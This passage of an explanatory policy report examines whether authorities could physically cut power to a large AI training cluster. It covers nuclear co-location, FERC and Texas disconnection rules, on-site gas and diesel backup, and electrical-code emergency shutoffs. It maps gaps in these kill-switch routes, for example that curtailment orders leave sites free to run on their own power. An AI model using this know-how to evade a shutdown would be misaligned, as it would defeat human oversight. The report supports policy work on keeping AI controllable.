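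In September 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from Three Mile Island Unit 1, a reactor that Constellation Energy closed in 2019 and that is now called the Crane Clean Energy Center. The plant will feed PJM's grid, with no direct connection to Microsoft's data centers, and Microsoft will count the output against what its data centers in the region use. If a utility disconnected one of those data centers, the contract would not keep its servers running.

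| Deal | Maximum power | Route | Announced timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon at Susquehanna, original | 960 MW | Directly from the plant | FERC refused the step from 300 to 480 MW in 2024 |
| Amazon at Susquehanna, restructured | 1,920 MW | Through the grid | Switch planned for spring 2026, full volume by 2032 |
| Amazon at Comanche Peak, Texas | 1,200 MW | Depends on the site's wiring | First deliveries in late 2027, full volume by 2032 |
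| Microsoft and Crane | 835 MW | Through the grid | Restart planned for 2027 |

The Comanche Peak contract with Vistra, the plant's owner, covers about half the output of the plant's two reactors. The contracted volume does not indicate whether the data center connects on the plant's side of the grid connection or the utility's side.

### Why a reactor needs outside power

A reactor keeps producing heat after it stops. The chain reaction ends within seconds, but the radioactive fragments in the fuel continue to decay. Engineers approximate the remaining heat as:

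heat = 0.062 × full heat output × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here t is the time since shutdown and T is the time the reactor ran before it, both in seconds. A reactor that generates 1,250 MW of electricity produces about 3,900 MW of heat. If it shut down after a year of operation, it would still give off about 39 MW of heat one hour later and 17 MW a day later. In most existing plants, electric pumps have to carry that heat away after the plant has stopped generating electricity.

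The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, requires in its General Design Criterion 17 that a plant have an on-site and an off-site power system, each able to keep the core cool if the other fails. The off-site system must have two physically independent circuits from the transmission network. The on-site system normally consists of batteries and emergency diesel generators with about seven days of fuel. These generators are meant for the plant's safety equipment and could not also power a large data center.

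Under the NRC's standard technical specifications, the template for each plant's operating limits, operators of a running reactor that loses both off-site circuits generally have 24 hours to restore at least one. If they can't, they have to shut the reactor down over the following hours. Some licenses allow more time if a risk calculation supports it. So even a conventional reactor that stayed on after losing the grid could probably supply a data center for only a day or two before its license required a shutdown, whatever fuel it had left.

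After the August 2003 blackout, the NRC also asked every plant, in Generic Letter 2006-02, how its operators would know whether the grid could still supply adequate voltage if their reactor shut down. The letter treats the grid as part of the plant's safety equipment.

### When the load disappears

Most American reactors would not get as far as the 24-hour limit. As at a gas plant that exports power, the turbine speeds up when the load disappears. Suppose one 1,250 MW reactor loses the grid and is left with the 100 MW cluster and about 60 MW of its own equipment. With an inertia constant of four seconds, reasonable for a large steam turbine, the frequency would initially rise by:

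60 × (1,250 − 160) ÷ (2 × 4 × 1,250) = 6.5 hertz per second

The turbine would be spinning 10% too fast in less than a second, so its valves snap shut to block the steam. Bypass pipes can send some of the steam straight to the condenser, which turns it back into water, but in many plants they can carry only a fraction of full flow.

In a boiling water reactor, the type at Susquehanna, the trapped steam raises the pressure in the reactor and collapses steam bubbles in the water around the fuel, which strengthens the chain reaction. The protection system therefore shuts the reactor down automatically (a "trip") as soon as the turbine valves snap shut, unless the reactor was already at low power (below about 30% in the NRC's standard specifications). Many pressurized water reactors, the type at Comanche Peak and Crane, have larger bypass systems and can keep running after losing up to about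 half their load, but losing the grid would remove 87% in this example.

With the right design, a nuclear plant can separate from the grid and keep running at low output to power its own equipment, which is called house-load operation. In the 2003 blackout, nine American reactors shut down automatically, while four in Ontario reduced their power, stayed hot and reconnected within hours. The Canadian designs could divert enough steam to keep the reactors running without supplying the grid.

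Westinghouse's AP1000, a newer American design, comes closer. It can lose its entire external load at full power without tripping, according to its design documents, and its turbine can then power the plant's own equipment. The NRC accepted one off-site power circuit instead of two because the safety systems rely on gravity, natural circulation and batteries. Two AP1000s operate at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. But powering a plant's own pumps is much easier than supplying a training cluster whose demand changes by tens of megawatts within seconds.

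A much bigger data center would leave a smaller surplus. If a 2,500 MW plant supplied 1,920 MW directly to the data center and used 125 MW itself, losing the grid would remove only about 18% of its load. But voltage and frequency would jump when the grid connection opened, and the data center's UPS systems might switch the computers to batteries, as others did across Northern Virginia. The plant would then lose the data center's load as well, within a fraction of a second.

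### If the grid is cut at a co-located site

Suppose the 100 MW cluster takes its power directly from a two-reactor plant of 2,500 MW. An authority that opened the plant's connections to the grid would set off roughly this sequence:

1. The cluster's computers switch to batteries.
2. The turbines speed up, their valves close and both reactors trip.
3. The plant's emergency diesel generators start, typically within about ten seconds, and power the pumps and other safety equipment.
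4. The data center's own diesel generators take over from the batteries about a minute after the cut.
5. The cluster runs on for the one to three days that a typical fuel store lasts, or longer with deliveries.

Removing a 100 MW customer this way would deprive the grid's other customers of about 2,400 MW of supply, enough for two million average American homes. The plant would also lose its outside power, which operators must report to the NRC as an emergency of the lowest class if it lasts 15 minutes. They could not restart the reactors until grid power returned, because the pumps needed to start a large reactor use many megawatts.

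Disconnecting the cable between the plant and the data center would be far less damaging. It would isolate one customer without affecting the power supply to the nuclear plant's safety systems. The reactors would keep running, and the cluster's 100 MW would flow into the grid. But the cluster would still have its own backup, so it would run at least as long as after the first kind of cut.

A reactor can also trip while the grid is healthy. The cluster could then draw power from the grid if its contract allowed it; otherwise, its protective equipment would disconnect it. In FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026), a group of industrial customers and Amtrak objects that many traditional large loads cannot shut off immediately when their on-site generation fails. A data center with working backup power, however, can disconnect from the grid immediately.

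The nuclear plant therefore adds little to how long the cluster can run after a disconnection. It could shorten that time if the developer treated two reactors as backup for each other and so bought fewer diesel generators.

### Small reactors that could run alone

Developers of small modular reactors, which generally produce up to 300 MW each, advertise some designs as able to run disconnected from the grid (island operation) and start without power from it, which most large reactors can't do. NuScale Power says a plant built from its 77 MW modules can do both. Each module can send all its steam past the turbine to the condenser, so its reactor can stay on while the electrical load falls. A small auxiliary generator would help start the first module, which could then power the equipment that starts the others.

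NuScale's reactors sit in a pool of water, and their safety systems need no electricity to keep the fuel cool. The NRC accepted this and exempted the design from the off-site power requirement in Criterion 17. In May 2025 it approved the 77 MW version. That approval covers the safety of the design, but it does not license a particular site or show that the plant could follow the load of an AI cluster on its own.

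The 100 MW cluster would need at least three of these modules. Two would supply up to 154 MW, but only 77 MW whenever one stopped for refueling or repairs. NuScale's first planned American plant would have had six, but the company and its utility partners canceled the project in November 2023 as costs rose and too few customers signed up.

Small reactors have worked away from large grids. The US Navy's PM-3A reactor supplied less than 2 MW to the McMurdo research station in Antarctica from 1962 to 1972, and every nuclear submarine powers itself at sea. The best current civilian example is the *Akademik Lomonosov*, a Russian barge with two 35 MW reactors that has served the remote Arctic town of Pevek since 2019. It feeds a small regional network with no link to Russia's main grid. Its two reactors would still leave the cluster 30 MW short, and a town's demand is much steadier than that of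 AI training.

| Plant or design | Electrical output | Approval | Experience running without a large grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuScale module | 77 MW | NRC design approval, 2025 | None, since nobody has built one |
| AP1000 | About 1,100 MW | NRC certification, with two units in service in Georgia | Designed to carry its own equipment |
| *Akademik Lomonosov* | 2 × 35 MW | Russian operating license | Supplies an isolated regional network |

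Other developers also want a grid connection. Oklo, whose first reactor application the NRC denied in 2022 for lack of information, is planning a 750 MW project in Virginia that combines several technologies. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project to PJM's interconnection study*, reports that Oklo failed to get the project back into PJM's current round of connection studies. The company said that missing the round would delay the project by at least 18 months, a wait that would be unnecessary if the project could do without the grid.

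If a small reactor supplied a cluster in island operation, neither a utility nor a pipeline company could cut off the cluster's power, and the reactor's fuel might last for years. But a reactor is probably the most closely supervised machine on any data center site. It runs under a federal license, and its operators can shut it down within seconds. Officials would know whom to call, which is less certain for a yard with 34 diesel generators.

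### FERC's rules for co-located loads

Until recently, PJM, whose grid serves more than 67 million people, had only non-binding guidance on connecting a large customer directly to a power plant. FERC opened a case on the question in February 2025 (FERC, 2025). It adopted PJM's definition of co-located load, which covers a customer connected to a plant's equipment on the plant's side of its grid connection. In December 2025, FERC ruled that PJM's existing terms were unclear and inconsistent and ordered new ones.

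The new rules let a co-located customer buy only as much grid service as it needs. In FERC's example, a 1,000 MW customer next to 900 MW of generation could reserve just 100 MW from the grid (Morton, 2026, *FERC Orders PJM To Revise Tariff To Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement*). In the same proportions, the cluster would draw 90 MW from the plant and 10 MW from the grid. Cutting the grid would take away a tenth of the cluster's power if the plant could run alone, and all of it if the plant tripped.

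PJM has to offer these customers four kinds of service:

- Full network service, the standard arrangement, in which the grid stands ready to supply the whole load.
- Interim service, which PJM can interrupt, until it finishes the upgrades needed for full service.
- Firm contract demand, which guarantees a fixed amount of grid power.
- Non-firm contract demand, which provides grid power only when there is room for it.

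A nuclear plant that already supplies the public cannot divert that capacity to a private customer until any transmission upgrades needed to keep the grid reliable are in service, and it must pay for those upgrades, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. This makes direct supply from an existing reactor slower and more expensive, which favors new plants.

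FERC filled in many of the details on June 18, 2026. Customers using any of the three limited services must install equipment that keeps their grid use within the agreed amount. If that equipment malfunctions once, PJM suspends the service for up to 120 days, and a second malfunction ends the agreement. Wilson, Li and Grostefon (2026), in *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part*, add that PJM will also end the agreement if the customer twice ignores an instruction to reduce its load. Customers who take more than they reserved pay a penalty at twice the firm rate, and the penalty rises if they keep doing it.

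FERC considered an extra charge for customers that stay connected but reserve little or no grid power. The transmission companies argued that such customers still rely on the grid for steady frequency, inertia and enough current to clear faults, and said they knew of no co-located customer, existing or proposed, that was choosing to run disconnected from the grid. Vistra, which opposed the size of the charge, argued that a customer reserving no service would rely on the grid only for frequency regulation and help restarting after a blackout. FERC found too little evidence to set a charge for now.

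The transmission companies had an interest in making customers look dependent on the grid, but they would also be among the first to hear of a customer planning to run disconnected from it. Their statement does not cover sites like VA2 in Virginia, which have no grid connection.

### Who may disconnect a co-located data center

PJM decides when a co-located customer has to reduce its grid use. It will curtail interim and non-firm service before firm service, and before it calls on other customers who have agreed to cut their demand in an emergency. PJM also proposed keeping the right to curtail the new services if continuing them "would endanger persons or property." That phrase probably refers to electrical hazards, and nobody seems to have tested whether it could cover a dangerous AI system.

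The local transmission company can physically disconnect the site. Developers of co-located data centers argued that harsh penalties, such as ending a customer's service, were therefore unnecessary, because the transmission company could cut the customer off manually. FERC did not dispute that the company could do this, but objected that the argument shifted responsibility for obeying the rules from the customer to the company. One electric cooperative asked for protection in case a disconnected customer claimed damages, but FERC saw no demonstrated need for it. A transmission company might still want that protection if asked to disconnect a multibillion-dollar cluster.

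The transmission companies told FERC that the customer and the plant may also own the breakers and protective equipment at their own facilities. The developers described automatic systems that monitor the flow of power at a site, adjust its consumption or generation, and disconnect it from the grid if necessary.

These powers all govern how much electricity a site draws from the grid, so a customer can fully comply with a curtailment instruction and keep computing. To halt a cluster, an authority would also need someone to disconnect the plant's direct feed and shut down the backup generators. Whether it can order this depends largely on state and emergency law.

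Federal and state authority overlap when a data center is beside a nuclear plant. Mondaq's *FERC Orders PJM To Reform Tariff For Co-Located Generation And Load* explains that FERC regulates the plant's connection to the interstate grid and the transmission service, while states regulate the retail sale of electricity to the data center. FERC has no authority over rates and service on most of the Texas grid, including at the Comanche Peak nuclear plant.

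The new services may also take years to arrive. PJM proposed to start them on June 1, 2029, and FERC told it to justify that date and consider introducing two of them earlier. National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation, and Large Load* (2026) reports that FERC also opened cases on large loads at every regional grid operator it regulates.

PJM wanted broader powers over data centers in general, and its board chose a plan under which large new customers would either bring their own generating capacity or accept curtailment, according to RTO Insider. On October 9, 2026, FERC rejected most of PJM's proposal. In FERC's view, curtailing customers for lacking matching new generation intrudes on the states' authority and may be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). PJM can therefore enforce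 limits that a co-located customer accepts as a condition of special service, but has much less freedom to impose them on one that has asked for ordinary service.

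## How many AI clusters could run without the grid

By mid-2026, only a handful of AI sites had their own working power plant, although developers had announced dozens. Most other sites had diesel generators, but some of the largest had no backup power for their AI chips.

### Working plants and announced plants

The most detailed count is in Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a mid-2026 Cleanview report, which lists 59 US data centers with about 90 GW of behind-the-meter power built or planned. Only four were generating any of it, with a combined capacity of 1,990 MW, about 2% of the total. xAI's two sites had 1,498 MW, Stargate Abilene in Texas had 360 MW, and Vantage's VA2 in Virginia had 132 MW. Another 1,094 MW was under construction at six sites, and the remaining 86 GW had been permitted or only announced. Using the regulator's higher July figure for Southaven would raise the operating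 total to about 2.5 GW.

Other trackers count different things. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, tracks on-site gas plants. *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports its worldwide figures from March, which draw on permits, news reports and company announcements. *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (Day and Chediak, 2026) gives an August update for the United States. Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit, counts US gas plants at any stage of development, and *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (Axios, 2026) reports its total.

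| Count | Area | Operating | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanview, mid-2026 | United States | 2 GW at 4 sites | About 87 GW at 55 sites |
| BloombergNEF, March 2026 | World | 2 GW | 114 GW in 115 projects |
| BloombergNEF, August 2026 | United States | Not given | 126 GW at 99 plants |
| Global Energy Monitor, mid-2026 | United States | Not given | 189 GW |

Geographic coverage explains little of the gap, because almost 90% of BloombergNEF's projects in March were in the United States. The standard of proof for including a project matters more. Thomas traced individual machines through permits and company filings, then checked the sites on satellite images. A tracker that accepts announcements will include many more projects, and Global Energy Monitor's own analyst told Axios that it is nearly impossible to tell which projects are realistic.

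Even Cleanview's 90 GW total includes a lot of speculative capacity. Two of its largest projects, Fermi America's in Texas (up to 17 GW) and Joule's in Utah (12 GW when finished), had no tenant. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that there had been no noticeable construction at Fermi's site for months, because the company can't raise the money without a tenant. If the total includes both projects at full size, they make up almost a third of it. BloombergNEF could find a target date for only 56% of the on-site gas capacity it tracked, according to its *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026).

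In late November 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, listed 99 AI data centers with a combined capacity of 20.4 GW, including cooling. On-site plants totaling 2 to 3 GW would equal about 10 to 15% of this capacity. The worldwide share is probably closer to half that, because Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the list covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, and most of the known on-site plants are at listed sites.

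### The forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Thomas expects 2.8 to 3.2 GW to be running in the United States by the end of 2026 and 5 to 13 GW by the end of 2027. Reaching 13 GW would require every project with a signed tenant to open on time, including 2.45 GW of fuel cells at Project Jupiter in New Mexico, which he thinks are unlikely to be finished in 2027. Without them, the total would be about 10.5 GW. His low figure of 5 GW is for a case in which many projects run into permit trouble, as Microsoft's supplier Nebius has with a 400 MW gas plant in New Jersey.

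SemiAnalysis's forecast is much higher. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) forecast more than 40 GW of behind-the-meter power by 2028. They estimate how much power new data centers will need, building by building, and subtract what the grid can supply. The rest has to come from behind-the-meter plants. They expect the grid to gain only about 15 GW of dependable capacity a year and to run out of spare capacity by 2027.

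This estimates how much power is needed, but it doesn't show that anyone can build the plants that fast. If they can't, some of the data centers will open late. BloombergNEF uses similar reasoning to estimate 48 GW of on-site gas by 2035, assuming the grid never connects more than 10 GW of new data centers a year. The two firms estimate similar amounts of power, but for dates about seven years apart.

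Latitude Media's podcast introduced Tim Hade, a senior vice president at the energy company Voltus, as someone who thinks the SemiAnalysis timeline is a fantasy. He says an off-grid data center takes three to four years to build at best, and that some electrical parts take 200 weeks to arrive. Few electricians and engineers know how to build what is effectively a private grid. He expects no more than 10 GW of off-grid data centers, most of it after 2028. He thinks flexible demand should fill the gap, with customers using batteries or cutting consumption in the few hours when the grid is short of power. Voltus sells that service, so he has a financial interest in this view, though SemiAnalysis also sells its energy forecasts.

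Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Hade criticizes the 40 GW figure as a forecast of off-grid sites, but Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also count sites that combine their own plant with a grid connection. Hade allows only 18 months, until the start of 2028, though "by 2028" could mean the end of that year, which would add 12 months. Three to four years is too long an estimate for at least some plants, since the turbines at Abilene took 13 months to build.

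Still, 40 GW looks very unlikely. Developers built 2 GW in the 18 months to mid-2026. Even if they reached Cleanview's range for the end of 2027, they would have to add another 27 to 35 GW in 2028 alone. Thomas could trace about 27 GW of permitted or installed equipment to a manufacturer. More than a third of BloombergNEF's projects are in Texas, where the governor recently announced a pause in data center approvals, according to Day and Chediak.

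Hade's 10 GW may be too low if it has to cover all types of behind-the-meter power. Developers plan to add about 7.8 GW in 2027 at campuses already under construction, which would bring the total to about 10.8 GW when added to the 3 GW expected by the end of 2026. (Thomas's much smaller figure of 1,094 MW under construction counts only sites where work on the power plant itself has begun.) The announced total has also grown quickly since February, when the first edition of Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* listed 46 sites and 56 GW.

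At least one large off-grid data center has been financed, although Jigar Shah, an energy investor who co-hosts the podcast, claimed that all the major data center investors refuse to finance off-grid sites. SemiAnalysis later reported that OpenAI was about to start up an off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with 1.4 GW of computing equipment and more than 500 gas engines. Before that report, Hade had said that no off-grid data center above 500 MW was operating anywhere, and that Colossus, now on the grid, was the only one anyone had ever built.

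### Bridge or permanent supply

A behind-the-meter plant can be a site's main source of power, a supplement to the grid or a future backup. Axios reports that the risk analysis firm Occam Edge counted 12 projects where on-site power is the main supply, with about 10.6 GW of announced capacity. Cleanview's list has five times as many projects and about eight times the capacity.

Some data centers use their own plants as the main supply only until they connect to the grid. VA2, for example, runs entirely on its own turbines today, with a grid connection planned. No tracker seems to have published a count of these "bridge" sites, but Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that most behind-the-meter sites are bridges, and Epoch AI expects almost every site with its own plant to get a grid connection at some point. The clearest exceptions are Joule's campus in Utah and the Monarch campus in West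 Virginia, which are planned without any utility connection.

The research firms SemiAnalysis and Cleanview disagree about whether Meta's campus in New Albany, Ohio, will stay off the regional grid. The pipeline company Williams is building two 200 MW power plants there for Meta. SemiAnalysis says Meta designed the campus never to join the grid. Cleanview points out that some buildings there are already connected, and expects Meta to connect the rest when its ten-year contract with Williams ends.

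Shah says most of the bridge power projects he sees are meant to last six months to a year. But Meta's data center in El Paso, which will have 813 small gas generators with a combined 366 MW, is due to spend its first five years off the grid, so the utility will have no connection to cut during that time.

A site's backup depends partly on how long it expects to wait for a grid connection. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, developers who expect to connect within about two years tend to buy diesel generators at the start, because they will soon need them. Developers who expect a much longer wait often leave out diesel and rely on spare gas generators. The sites that are most independent of the utility may therefore have the least backup if their gas supply stops.

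Once a data center that ran on its own gas plant connects to the grid, the plant may not stay as backup. Gas generators are scarce, so the developer may move them to another site that is waiting for power. An authority couldn't tell from the original permit whether the plant was still there.

### Stargate Abilene

Stargate Abilene is the best documented example of a site that could supply only part of its own power. The developer Crusoe built the campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Each of the eight buildings has about 103 MW of computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates that each building draws about 147 MW in total, or nearly 1.2 GW for the campus.

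Ten gas turbines totaling 360 MW stand beside the buildings. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* dates their completion to January 2026 and quotes Crusoe as saying that the campus draws primarily on the Texas grid. *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September, Crusoe's chief data center officer described the plant as a 300 MW supplement to limited utility power while the company waits for more grid capacity. The 300 MW figure may be rounded, or it may be what the turbines can deliver in practice.

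The share of the campus that these turbines could power has shrunk as new buildings opened. The table combines Cleanview's figure for the plant with the construction dates in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

| Date in 2026 | Buildings operating | Campus load at full power | Share the turbines could carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2 | 294 MW | All of it |
| May | 4 | 588 MW | 61% |
| September | 6 | 882 MW | 41% |
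| November | 8 (estimated) | 1,176 MW | 31% |

Cutting the grid connection in January 2026 might have changed very little, provided the turbines were running and could operate without the grid. By November, the same cut would have removed more than two-thirds of the site's power. That would almost certainly have tripped the turbines unless the site's controls immediately disconnected most of the buildings.

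If the operator then restarted the turbines, they could power two of the eight buildings with some capacity to spare. Epoch AI estimates that two buildings hold the equivalent of about 255,000 H100 chips, more than three times as many as the 100 MW cluster. On a campus this size, backup power for less than a third of the load can still keep one of the world's larger AI clusters running.

Abilene, as a bridge-power site, reportedly has no separate diesel backup. Global Energy Monitor's *Longhorn Data Center power station* lists its turbines as able to burn diesel as well as gas, but that would help only if the site stored a lot of diesel. The same page lists another 1,398 MW of turbines that Crusoe had planned for 2027. That would be enough for the whole campus, but Crusoe hasn't said where all the turbines it ordered will go, and some may serve a 900 MW site it is developing next door for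 Microsoft.

A grid disconnection would affect OpenAI's other Stargate sites very differently. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists seven US sites. Two, with a planned total of 4.2 GW, would use on-site gas. A third, of 1.2 GW, would get most of its power from its own generation and storage. The sites in Wisconsin, Michigan and Ohio, with up to 3 GW in total, would use the grid. Abilene is the only site listed with both on-site gas and grid power.

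New rules in Texas may make it easier to see how much of such a site's power comes from the grid and how much is generated on site. Since July 2026, a large customer that builds its own generation can accept a fixed limit on the power it draws from the grid. In the grid operator's example, a 1,000 MW site never draws more than 100 MW from the grid. Anyone who knew the limit would know the most power the site could lose if it were disconnected.

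### AI halls without full backup

Some very large AI sites instead rely on the grid alone. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the company's Fairwater data center near Atlanta. Microsoft chose the site for its reliable grid power, and says this lets it do without on-site generation, UPS systems and duplicate power feeds for the AI chips. The site has energy storage, but Microsoft mentions it only as a way to smooth the power swings of large jobs.

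Epoch AI ranks Fairwater Atlanta as the fifth-largest known AI data center, with 636 MW of computing equipment. If the utility disconnected it, the chips would probably stop within seconds or minutes, depending on the size of the site's energy storage and whether it can run without the grid. Microsoft's statement about backup power covers only the AI chips, so the machines that store data and run the network may well have backup. Microsoft links Fairwater sites with a dedicated network and can shift work among them, so a job that stopped in Atlanta might continue in Wisconsin.

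Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that Meta has similarly left backup generators out of many of the AI data centers it builds for itself, including Prometheus, its New Albany campus. Those sites aim to be available 99% of the time ("two nines"). Each additional nine cuts the permitted downtime by a factor of ten.

The reason is mostly money. SemiAnalysis puts backup generators at roughly $1 million per megawatt and thinks they add about one nine. For the 100 MW cluster, that is $100 million. At the $10 million to $12 million a year that Thomas gives as the revenue from each megawatt, the cluster earns $1 billion to $1.2 billion a year. Going from 99% to 99.9% would save 0.9% of that:

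0.009 × $1 billion to $1.2 billion = $9 million to $11 million a year

The generators would take nine to eleven years to pay for themselves, which is probably longer than the chips will stay in service. If the grid already supplies power 99.9% of the time, the savings would be a tenth as large and the generators would take about a century to pay for themselves. Microsoft expects 99.99% availability from the grid at Atlanta, so generators would make even less sense there.

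This calculation assumes that an hour without power costs only an hour of revenue, which is roughly true of training. A training run regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters and the other values it needs to continue. After a power failure, the operator loads the latest checkpoint and repeats the work done since then. On average, each failure costs:

lost time = outage + restart time + half the interval between checkpoints

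With a checkpoint every 30 minutes and a 45-minute restart, a brief outage sets a training run back one hour on average, or about 0.14% of a month-long run. Longer outages are expensive, but a data center can recover from them. Axios mentions reports that the Abilene data center went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment, and OpenAI still uses it.

Outages do more harm to live services than to training, because customers notice them at once and may have contracts that penalize them. Thomas thinks this is why so many of the biggest behind-the-meter projects serve companies that mainly train models. SemiAnalysis thinks AI companies are now so short of computing power that they accept more downtime for live services too. If that is right, halls without backup could become common for live services as well as for training.

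At Prometheus, cutting the grid would affect some halls and not others. Drone footage from August led Epoch AI to conclude that turbines with a capacity of about 139 MW were running at one of the two Williams plants and feeding four buildings. The second plant hadn't started its turbines. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* puts the campus at 471 MW of computing equipment in early October, or roughly 570 to 710 MW with cooling and other overhead. So the plant could supply about a fifth to a quarter of the site. Those four buildings would keep running after a disconnection, while grid-fed halls without generators would stop. (The campus also includes buildings that Meta rents from other companies, and these may have generators of their own.)

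Nobody has published a count of AI data halls without full backup. Epoch AI says only that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than a site's peak load, and that this is increasingly true of the largest AI data centers. A single site's backup capacity is often public, because the air permit for its diesel generators normally lists their number and size.

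## Switches on the site and legal powers to use them

A switch can halt a cluster only if it sits between the computers and every source that can power them. The utility's breaker is upstream of the batteries and generators, so opening it starts them. American safety codes call for switches closer to the computers, mostly to protect firefighters and electricians. Several laws let officials order a large customer off the grid, though most of these laws leave the customer free to keep computing on its own power.

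### Disconnects for computer rooms

The main American rules are in the National Electrical Code, a model code published by the National Fire Protection Association that states and cities adopt into law, often with changes. Its Article 645 covers rooms for information technology (IT) equipment. A room that follows the article needs a way to disconnect all its electronic equipment, and a similar one for the cooling that serves only that room. According to EC&M's *Understanding Requirements for IT Equipment*, the disconnect can cover the whole room or designated zones within it.

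Backup power is one reason for the article. Lamendola points out in *National Electrical Code Top Ten Tips* that a computer room still has power after firefighters shut off the main switch, because the computers are on a UPS and may also have a generator. Firefighters who believed the power was off could get a fatal shock. The room disconnect is downstream of the backup, so it stops the computers whichever source is feeding them.

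Losing the computing is acceptable in a fire. EC&M's *Protecting Information Technology Equipment and the NEC* observes that if a room needs a rescue team, its computers are about to fail anyway. Operators worry more that someone will press the switch by mistake. Installers have long fitted breakaway locks, and since 2011 the code has explicitly allowed extra guards against accidental use.

A data center may not have an emergency power-off switch. Article 645 of the National Electrical Code is optional, and designers choose it because it permits less strict wiring methods, according to EC&M's *Exploring Requirements for Information Technology Equipment*. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NEC 645 Might Not be for You* says that a room wired under the code's ordinary chapters doesn't need the switch, and that IT managers dread these switches as single points of failure.

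The code also lets an operator leave out the remote control for systems that need to run continuously for reasons such as public safety, national security or business continuity. The operator must then have an approved procedure for cutting the power, qualified staff available at all times to guide emergency crews, and fire protection. An AI company could probably claim business continuity. An authority that wanted to stop such a room would then depend on the operator's staff.

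California's written rule is stricter. *8 CA Code of Regs 2565.3* requires a disconnect for IT equipment rooms, except for certain integrated electrical systems. The national rules have also changed. In *Understanding the 2026 NEC Changes to Article 645*, a post on a building-code forum, jar546 says people have always argued about the article, mostly because of its emergency power-off rules. States adopt new editions of the code at different speeds, so the requirement depends on where and when the operator built the site.

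Where the switch exists, it works without relying on any software on the servers, which is one of the main advantages people see in cutting the power. A definition NFPA drafted for the 2026 code describes the remote control as a device and circuit that operates the disconnect through a relay (a simple electrically operated switch) or something equivalent. But the code requires a disconnect for a room or zone. A 100 MW cluster fills many rooms, and nothing in the article requires one switch for a whole campus.

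### Generators, batteries and the fire marshal

The electrical code separately requires a permanently installed generator to have a disconnect for its output and a way to shut down the engine. A generator above 15 kilowatts also needs an emergency stop outside its room or enclosure, so that nobody has to approach a burning machine. Once stopped this way, the engine must stay off until someone resets it by hand. All 34 of the cluster's diesel generators are far above 15 kilowatts.

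Large stationary batteries need a disconnect too. If a UPS is inside an Article 645 room, the room's disconnect generally also has to separate the battery from its load. The cells still hold energy after they are disconnected, so damaged cells can still burn or shock someone.

Commercial buildings with standby power must list the type and location of each standby source on a sign at the main electrical entrance, because these sources can still power the building after the main switch is turned off.

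These devices are mainly for people who already have a reason to be on the site, such as technicians and fire crews. The widely used model building and fire codes also let local officials have a building's utility service disconnected in an emergency to remove an immediate hazard to life or property. This is one of the few powers that an official could use against a single building within minutes. However, the codes were written for hazards such as fires, gas leaks and exposed wires, and a court might not accept that a program running on the servers is such a hazard. Disconnecting the utility service would also start the site's backup power.

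### Texas Senate Bill 6

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025), usually called Senate Bill 6, is the best-known American law on disconnecting data centers. It gives most of its powers to the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates the grid in most of the state, and to the state's utility commission. Only some of its provisions are limited to loads of 75 MW or more, though news reports often describe the whole law that way.

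| Provision | Customers it covers | When it applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup or curtailment | New or expanded sites above 75 MW whose backup can carry at least half their load | In a grid emergency, after ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy | The customer runs its backup or reduces its load |
| Mandatory curtailment | Most customers that connect at transmission voltage after 2025, whatever their size | When ERCOT orders utilities to cut off customers to save the grid ("firm load shed") | The utility curtails the load |
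| Paid reductions | Volunteers with a demand of at least 75 MW | Before an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice | The customer reduces its demand until the emergency ends |
| Co-location | New large loads that join an existing power plant | Under conditions the commission sets | The customer may have to reduce its load |

Under the first provision, ERCOT can have the utility require a customer "to either deploy the customer's on-site backup generating facilities or curtail load." The 100 MW cluster could therefore comply by starting its diesel generators, without shutting down any chips.

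This choice applies only to some kinds of on-site power. The bill defines backup as generation that cannot export to the ERCOT grid and can serve at least 50% of the site's demand. If the cluster had a 30 MW plant, or a 120 MW gas plant that also sold power, the first provision would not apply, but the second still could if the site had connected after 2025.

Mandatory curtailment looks more like a shutdown, because the utility can act without waiting for the customer. The utility must also have a protocol for it, including any necessary equipment, before the customer connects. This is close to the switch Horn wanted governments to require on grounds of grid health, and Texas is installing it without any law about AI. But the text doesn't forbid the customer from running on its own power afterward.

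The trigger for these powers is just as limiting, because they all depend on a shortage or some other threat to the grid. If a dangerous AI system were running in Texas on a mild day with plenty of electricity, Senate Bill 6 would give ERCOT no reason to act.

The commission applied the co-location provision on July 24, 2026, in a case described in White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*. Crusoe, the developer of Stargate Abilene, had planned a 260 MW data center in partnership with Google beside a 265.5 MW wind farm in Armstrong County. A neighboring data center already drew on the wind farm and had to be able to give up 265.5 MW within 30 minutes. The developers objected to a second such obligation, which would bring the total to 525.5 MW, about twice what the wind farm could produce.

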